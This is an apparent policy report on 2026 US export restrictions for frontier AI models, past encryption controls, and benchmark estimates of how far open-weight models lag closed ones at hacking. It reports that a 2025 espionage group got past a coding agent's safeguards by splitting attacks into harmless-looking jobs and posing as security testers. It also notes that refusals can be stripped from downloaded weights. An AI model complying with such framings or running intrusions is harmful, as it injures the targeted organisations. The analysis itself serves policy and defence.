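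### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary scheme

On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted Mythos 5's approved users, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The company said it had shown officials what the model could do and was limiting the release at their request. It called the limit a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. According to Axios, it also complained that the government reviews were unsustainable.

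No export-control letter to OpenAI has become public. The government had ordered another company to limit its release, but OpenAI limited its own after being asked. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that did not agree. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios the day after the shutdown, and described the result as licensing in all but name.

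In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignored the path in the executive order. The scheme of 2 June was still formally voluntary, but a developer with a model as capable as Mythos risked losing its foreign customers, and perhaps all its customers, if it stayed out.

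### The restriction as evidence

The June restriction shows how quickly the American government can turn off a closed model. Users lost access less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. This was easier because Anthropic was an American company and either controlled the computers its models used or had contracts with the firms that ran them. It also had a lot to lose, because weeks earlier it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $900 billion. The government could not have used such a letter to take Kimi K2.7 away from people who had already downloaded it.

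The episode shows much less about a restriction aimed only at foreigners, because no such restriction ever operated. Lutnick had ordered an arrangement in which Americans keep a model and foreigners need a licence. Anthropic instead shut out everyone, then let in a list of American institutions and their foreign staff, and then reopened Fable 5 to the world. It is still unknown whether a developer could restrict only foreigners without either losing most of its customers or letting many foreigners through.

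The episode also can't show that the restriction prevented harm. Fable 5 had already been public for three days, so anyone who had found the technique by then could have used it and kept the results. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched those three days for misuse, but it did not say in its 30 June account whether it had. On 12 June it said that nobody had told it of a bypass that led to a harmful result.

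Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale after the shutdown. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used either model the same evening to get what Amazon's researchers had obtained. The restriction could only have prevented attacks that needed Fable 5, and the public evidence includes no such attack.

Even a count of cyberattacks during those eighteen days would not help much in judging whether the restriction worked. It would not show how many attacks would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online, and the shutdown took the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Criminals might also wait until October to exploit a flaw they found in June. One would expect a low count if the restriction worked, but also if the bypass had been harmless from the start.

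It is also unclear whether the cut-off achieved the aim of slowing a rival state. In July Moussouris wrote that it had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who had been training their models partly on the outputs of American ones, but had not slowed them down. She may well be right, but the effect of an eighteen-day cut-off would not show up in any measure of how fast a country's models improve.

The government demonstrably gained bargaining power. Within three weeks it had a fix for one technique and promises about future models. Whether it could have obtained the fix without the shutdown is disputed. The source close to the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for neither fixing the problem nor pausing access, while the source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no details.

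The decision might still have been a sensible precaution, depending on what officials knew on 12 June, but they have released very little of that information. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that they had still given no official explanation six days later. The four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried him. If other models did have it, withdrawing Fable 5 would have kept that ability from very few people.

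## What do earlier export controls on software show?

In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export strong encryption software, even though foreigners could get some of it elsewhere. People still draw lessons for AI from that period. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, gives a common version, that export restrictions "can work, for a while" but encourage foreign suppliers, who then stay in business. Jamison gives no example, but the record of the encryption controls is detailed enough to check both parts of the claim.

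### What the encryption rules restricted

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one minute would need about 45 days to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

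Until 1996 the State Department treated almost all encryption as a munition. It generally let companies export products with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use any encryption at home. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Encryption Export Controls* records how the limits loosened. In the table, DES is the 56-bit cipher the government had adopted as its standard. "Key recovery" means a way for someone other than the users, such as the police, to get the key.

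| Date | Commercial encryption that companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | 40-bit keys; some DES software, for banks and American-controlled subsidiaries |
| From late 1996 | 56-bit keys if the maker agreed to develop key recovery within two years; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise, except to embargoed or terrorist-listed countries; longer keys for insurers, health organisations and some others |
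| From January 2000 | Any length, after a technical review, to non-government buyers outside seven countries; retail products to government buyers there too |

The US government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, including those of armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. From 1996 it also used export licences to bargain, letting companies export products with longer encryption keys if they built in key recovery. It dropped that condition two years later. By then, according to a government advisory committee, foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that every American product had a back door.

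Some controls remained after the change of January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licensing for strong encryption exported to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

### Did the controls fail, or did they cause a delay?

The first argument that the encryption controls failed outright is that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that websites beyond the reach of American law gave away the source code of most popular strong ciphers, and it called the controls "futile" at best. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES, and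 on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. This counts against the controls if they were meant to stop terrorists from encrypting their messages, because a terrorist group needs only one good product.

The survey has weaknesses. Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of it. The team had little time and found most of the new products by searching the web. The survey counted products, not users, and identified strong ciphers in only about a fifth of them. The Commerce Department maintained that American encryption was better on the whole. It based this claim on a classified survey of 28 products and blacked out the analysis in the public copies, so outsiders could not check it.

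The argument that export controls delayed the use of encryption concerns ordinary users, who encrypt their messages only if their software does it for them. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, found that American companies still dominated the world software market and that the controls "may have discouraged" them from improving the security of general-purpose programs. The industry also complained that it was impractical to make one product for Americans and another for everyone else. If that was true, limiting exports also limited what Americans could buy, much as Anthropic shut out American users in June 2026 in order to exclude foreign ones.

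Because of the American export rules, German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers, so a small German company called Brokat sold it to them. Within about four years Brokat had half of Europe's internet banking market. By then encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, and the company had moved into other kinds of electronic commerce, so its business no longer depended on the American rules. This one case supports both halves of Jamison's claim.

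It is harder to show that the controls created a whole foreign industry. The number of foreign products rose from 656 to 805 in the seventeen months before the survey, but the internet's rapid growth would have raised demand anyway. Hoffman and colleagues left the causes to later research.

The controls seem to have delayed the spread of strong encryption in everyday software. They failed to stop people who looked for it, who could find it throughout. An intelligence agency might still have counted the result as a partial success, since not every target looked for strong encryption, but it also left law-abiding people easier to spy on. The length of the delay is uncertain, though the gap of more than three years between the joint study and the rules of January 2000 gives a rough idea. None of these works measured how much traffic went unprotected because of the controls, and some developers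 would have left strong encryption out anyway.

### The lawsuits over published code

The encryption rules also treated putting a program on a website as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Today's export regulations, however, don't cover published AI model weights, and lawsuits from the 1990s are part of the argument over whether Congress could change that.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He built it around a one-way hash function, a procedure that turns data into a short string that nobody can turn back into the data. The government restricted the export of ciphers but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show how easily anyone could turn a hash function into a cipher. Officials told him he needed a licence to export the source code, the paper describing it,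 or even instructions in English, though they later dropped the claim about the paper. He sued in February 1995.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence amounted to censorship before publication. She objected in particular to the "boundless discretion" the requirement gave officials. They faced no time limit once they had referred an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought that most people who export source code want it for what it does, and that Bernstein was an exception.

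The decision is weaker as a precedent than it may appear. The court withdrew it four months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. Officials then told Bernstein that he could post his code. He challenged the new rules, but a government lawyer said at a hearing in October 2002 that the government would not enforce several parts of them, according to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). The judge ruled in July 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to sue, according to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016). A different appeals court also held in April 2000 that the Constitution protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

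These courts dealt with source code, which people write and read. Fletcher expressly took no view on object code, the translated version that a computer runs. A writer in Lawfare argues that Fletcher's reasoning does not cover model weights because they work only as instructions for machines. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude in *Securing the Weights* that weights should not get constitutional protection. The digital-rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls, replies that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns.

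The sceptics have the better argument on the narrow question of precedent. Researchers do study weights, but they don't use them to explain ideas to each other. The case for applying the precedent to the program that runs a model is much stronger, because that program is ordinary source code. This matters mainly for proposals to restrict open-weight models, because developers of closed models aren't trying to publish their weights.

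The State Department let another plaintiff, Karn, export a book containing the source code of some ciphers but not a diskette with the same code. Karn argued that the ciphers were already widely available abroad. The judge called this a disagreement about foreign policy and refused to consider it.

### Foreign availability as a legal test

The arms-export law did not require officials to consider foreign supply, so Karn had no statute to cite. The Commerce Department's regulations do require a review of foreign supply, but when the government moved control of commercial encryption to the department in 1996, it exempted those products. Officials knew that strong encryption existed abroad, and they made sure that this alone could not end the control. The exemption is still in force.

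For other items, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions. The country must actually be able to get a competing item, the item must come from a source outside American jurisdiction, its quality must be comparable, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective. A company can submit evidence, and the Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide. If all the conditions hold, the Secretary lifts the national-security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse it. The president can overrule the Secretary on national-security grounds but must then negotiate with the governments concerned to cut off the foreign supply.

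A Chinese open-weight model would easily meet the condition on quantity, since anyone can copy the file. An American one might not count as a foreign source, at least until someone abroad hosted a copy. The condition on quality is more difficult. The regulation compares items on their main characteristics, including any relevant to the purpose of the control, so if the government restricted a model for its hacking ability, officials could compare hacking ability. That is more sensible than the January 2025 rule on weights, which compared models on an average of general benchmarks.

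The test also compares foreign and American products at a single date, which suits machine tools better than AI models. If foreign models always trail the best American one by six months, they will fail the test on any date, even though they reach each restricted ability half a year later. A company could use the test to get an older model released from control, but not to show that restricting the newest one achieves only a short delay.

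The procedure is also based on a 1979 law that Congress largely repealed in 2018, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia and Lithuania as well as Russia and China.

Congress addressed effectiveness again in 2018. Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code sets up a process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that need controls. They must consider how far each technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. They must also allow public comment. The duty to consider effectiveness is weak, because officials may impose a control even if they conclude that it would work badly. If an international control body has not adopted the control within three years of an American proposal, the agency in charge may consider whether to continue alone,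 but it does not have to stop.

Even a weak duty to consider whether a restriction could work makes officials ask the question. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under section 4817 without an interagency review, it seems to have skipped the stage at which the law would have required it to do so.

The full process has a poor record, though. About a year and a half after Congress ordered it, Hirschhorn, in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, suggested that officials had listed so little because Congress had asked for something close to "a null set", or an empty category. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* summarises a later report, which complained that Commerce had asked for public comments, most recently in August 2020, and then done nothing more. A review at that pace would be too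 slow to be useful for a model that competitors may match within months. The June letter was issued without a review, which avoided the delay, but a short review with a deadline in weeks would also have been possible.

### How much is an AI model like a cipher?

A closed frontier model is much easier to control than a cipher was. Bernstein's code would have fitted in an envelope, and by 1999, 512 foreign companies made or sold encryption products. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier models, and that the cost of the leading models grows two to three and a half times each year. A company like Brokat could not easily build such a model. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a company that had sold a cipher abroad could not get it back.

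Open-weight models are closer to the encryption case, because people in any country can copy the file. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the website Hugging Face offered more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions on home computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. The resemblance is weaker for the largest models, such as Kimi K3. People could encrypt email on their own computers at home, but most would have to rent chips to run these models, and the owner of the chips could in principle notice what they were doing.

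A sound 128-bit cipher remains good enough for almost any purpose for a long time, so once foreigners had one, the United States gained little by withholding a better one. AI models, by contrast, are still improving, so a government that withholds the newest model may be withholding something useful even after last year's model is available everywhere. The history of encryption controls is therefore weak evidence that restrictions on closed models are futile.

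## How far behind the best closed models are the ones anyone can download?

How much a government gains by withholding the newest closed model depends on how soon people can download an equally capable one. Two government institutes and several private groups have measured this lag, and most of their estimates for the open-weight models of 2026 are between three and eight months. The estimates differ largely because the groups tested different things.

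### How testers measure a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on some test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

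The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60. The lag does not measure the difference in scores. If a developer releases a much better closed model, the difference in ability widens at once, but the lag stays the same until an open-weight model reaches the new level.

The method also works only for levels that open-weight models have already reached. Suppose closed models reach level A in January and level B in April, and an open-weight model reaches A in June. The measured lag is five months. If no open-weight model has reached B by December, the lag at B is at least eight months, but it can't go into an average yet. Averages therefore tend to understate the lag after closed models jump ahead.

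In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts the two among the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute has seen since it began testing in 2023.

### The main estimates

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one general index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were three months behind the best closed models on average. In May 2026 it put the lag for the leading open-weight models since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. The 90 per cent range for that gap is 7 to 11 points, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*.

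Scores for single models are much less certain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, is 148 to 159. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025 (150), and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6 (158). The range alone is therefore consistent with a lag of eight months or with no lag.

CAISI, the American government's testing body, reported a longer lag in May 2026, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In October, Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking alone, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are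 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Source | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | General | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 (from release dates) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 (from release dates) |
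| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones. This makes little difference at present because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

### Why one model can have several lags

The size of the gap depends on the test, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But CFR, the think tank that Froman heads, points out that DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind in the text of its technical paper. AISI found a five-month lag on short hacking tasks, and CAISI found an eight-month lag overall.

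CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, and two of them are not public. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language and CAISI checks the new version against hidden test cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, the scores were 74 and 81. Both models got at least 96 per cent on three mathematics competitions, so those tests barely distinguish them. An index with many easy or public tests will make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are on harder work.

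To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task one time in five, its odds of success are 0.25. GPT-5.5's extra 460 points multiply those odds by about 14, so it should solve the same task nearly four times in five.

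The lag differs between subjects, so a single figure for ability has the same weakness as the benchmark averages in the January 2025 rule. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, well above Epoch's general average.

### AISI's tests of hacking

AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen of them suit a technically minded person with little security knowledge, and eight need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

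The second kind is a simulated company network, which AISI calls a cyber range. AISI reports one range in detail, "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and recorded the average number of steps the model completed.

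GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

The lag therefore seems greater on long attacks than on short tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar result from the security company Irregular, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and found it strongest on small, well-defined problems. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has few such networks. It also can't tell from the step counts alone whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to break into the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

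AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the newer range of four to seven months suggests that open-weight models were catching up. The older figures come from internal tests that outsiders cannot check, but other evidence from that year fits them. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released in November 2025, scored below Opus 4 on both hacking benchmarks, although Opus 4 was more than five months older. It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but Epoch used different tests, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

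### What it costs to run the models

AISI also compared prices, using those that the developers advertise for their own services. A full run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the short tasks, AISI compared only those that both models in a pair always solved:

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
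|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The open-weight models look especially cheap in these figures because they were compared with closed developers' expensive models. CAISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar general ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented or purchased chips will also not pay the advertised price, and AISI did not use the developers' own services for its open-weight tests.

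### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, after Moonshot AI had put it online but before it published the weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 possible achievements it reaches across all the tasks. The least serious is crashing V8. More serious ones include reading or changing memory that should be out of reach, and the most serious is running any code the attacker likes, which can give the attacker control of the target.

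On a test of cyber capabilities, Kimi K3 scored about 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report. Kimi K3 did not run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. Its score came from partial progress, which is worth much less to an attacker. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 trailed by so much.

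The other test was AISI's 32-step network:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. An attacker may not mind failing often if each attempt takes few resources and nobody notices the failures. If the true success rate were one in ten, ten separate attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

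The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. Their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure the attack could be completed. A real company's network might have a less obvious path through it or someone monitoring it.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without the stated bad intent. People who have the weights can also remove the refusals.

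The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a few of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They did not say how many months behind the model is. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them.

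### Errors in both directions

Elicitation means getting the best out of a model with suitable instructions, tools and settings, and a tester who does it badly can underestimate the model. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Even on school mathematics, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. An attacker who has the weights can also train the model on hacking, so the best attacker may get more from it than the institutes did.

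Testers may also get a worse version of the model than its developer intended, because hosting companies do not all run open-weight models the same way. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and running them on its own cloud servers. It then reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly.

Benchmarks that a developer has prepared for produce the opposite error. A company can train a model on problems like those in a public test, or the answers may get into its training data by accident. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's unpublished PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Preparation may not account for all of that difference, since PortBench's tasks also take longer than those in most public tests.

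Narrow tests can mislead too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. Semgrep tested for one type of flaw, in which a website lets a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, while two setups of Anthropic's coding agent scored 37 and 28. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 per cent. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's tools solved 35. In Semgrep's test, the software around the model mattered more than the choice of model, so neither result is good evidence that the models themselves were equal.

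The institutes also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure what the models can do. Members of the public face filters that block many of the same requests. The measured lag is therefore right for comparing abilities, but it overstates the advantage that an ordinary customer of the closed service has over someone who downloads a model. A criminal who can't get past the filters may already gain no advantage from using the closed service.

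### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

None had by July 2026. CAISI put GLM-5.2 through the same tests as Mythos Preview and the best public models of the time:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hard hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
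| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 was almost level on science questions and far behind on hacking and programming. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench later that month, also well short of Mythos Preview. The two sets of runs are not quite comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other, but that difference is too small to explain the 25-point gap.

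When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time for tests with vetted security partners and planned to let anyone download the weights afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published its own ExploitBench score. That score is hard to compare with CAISI's 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, because CAISI wrote its own version of the test and chose its own limits.

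Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 "by all measures" crosses the threshold Mythos set. He writes about open models and says he is not a security expert. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag seems to contradict him. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from the estimate's publication in October gives March or April, when Mythos Preview may have existed, but testers normally count from the release.

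GLM-5.3 is in any case good at developing cyberattacks. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Lambert explains that one of these attacks let the attacker copy files from a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. In July, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any ExploitBench task. But the Firefox work concerned a different browser and probably allowed far more computation, so it doesn't measure how much better GLM-5.3 is. It also can't be used to calculate the lag behind closed models without knowing when one of them could first do the same.

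In a November test, the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites a report in WIRED. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the goals, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a newer closed model that OpenAI offers only to approved users, met 81 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get through one company's network to reach another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

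This gap is smaller than the one the institutes found in July, but Vals used different networks, counted goals differently and did not compare DeepSeek's model with Mythos Preview. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a stronger specialised model of the same name and described it as a major leap in security research, so the closed developers had already improved on their earlier models again.

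An open-weight model may therefore have caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking, but this is unproven. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if GLM-5.3 does match it, the lag at that level was a little under five months. If no open-weight model had matched it by December, the lag had reached eight months and was still growing.

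## How much of the danger comes from older and smaller models?

A restriction on the newest closed models can only prevent harm that requires them. If a criminal can do the same damage with last year's model, it hardly matters how far open-weight models lag behind. Older models seem capable of much of the AI-assisted hacking on record. The newest ones have mattered most for finding unknown flaws in well-tested software and turning them into working attacks. There is little evidence on this question for biological weapons.

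### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

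Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage. Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

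Any model Anthropic offered that September is now well behind the newest ones. On the British institute's simulated company network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 has since got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the campaign. The attackers' other tools were mostly free, standard security programs. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses: unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet.

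A group could therefore probably attempt something similar today with a downloaded model, whatever the government did about Fable 5. Such a group would also be harder to catch. Anthropic banned the earlier group's accounts as it found them and warned the victims, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done.

The campaign shows that an older model can run most of an attack. But it succeeded against few of its 30 targets, which may mean that the 2025 model was barely good enough for the job. A newer model might have got into many more.

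### Small models and the flaws Mythos Preview found

In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Researchers had already made a similar comparison in April, using much harder flaws that Anthropic had publicised to show what Mythos Preview could do.

The best-known test came from AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding software flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE took two of Anthropic's examples, extracted the function (a short section of a program) that contained each flaw, and asked eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, to assess it. Each model got a single request and could not use tools or run the code.

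One flaw had been in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, for 17 years. The program copied data from the network into a fixed space without checking that it would fit. All eight models found this flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The other flaw had been in a similar system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. Finding it requires working out that two numbers can be so far apart that the program compares them wrongly. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw, and another called the code "robust".

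The perfect score on FreeBSD overstates the models' ability. After a reader challenged it, AISLE showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b called it safe every time, and three models reported a flaw every time. The models did identify the right cause in the faulty version, so they weren't just guessing. But someone who ran them over a whole operating system would get many false alarms.

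AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed that, but several proposed other solutions, which AISLE did not test.

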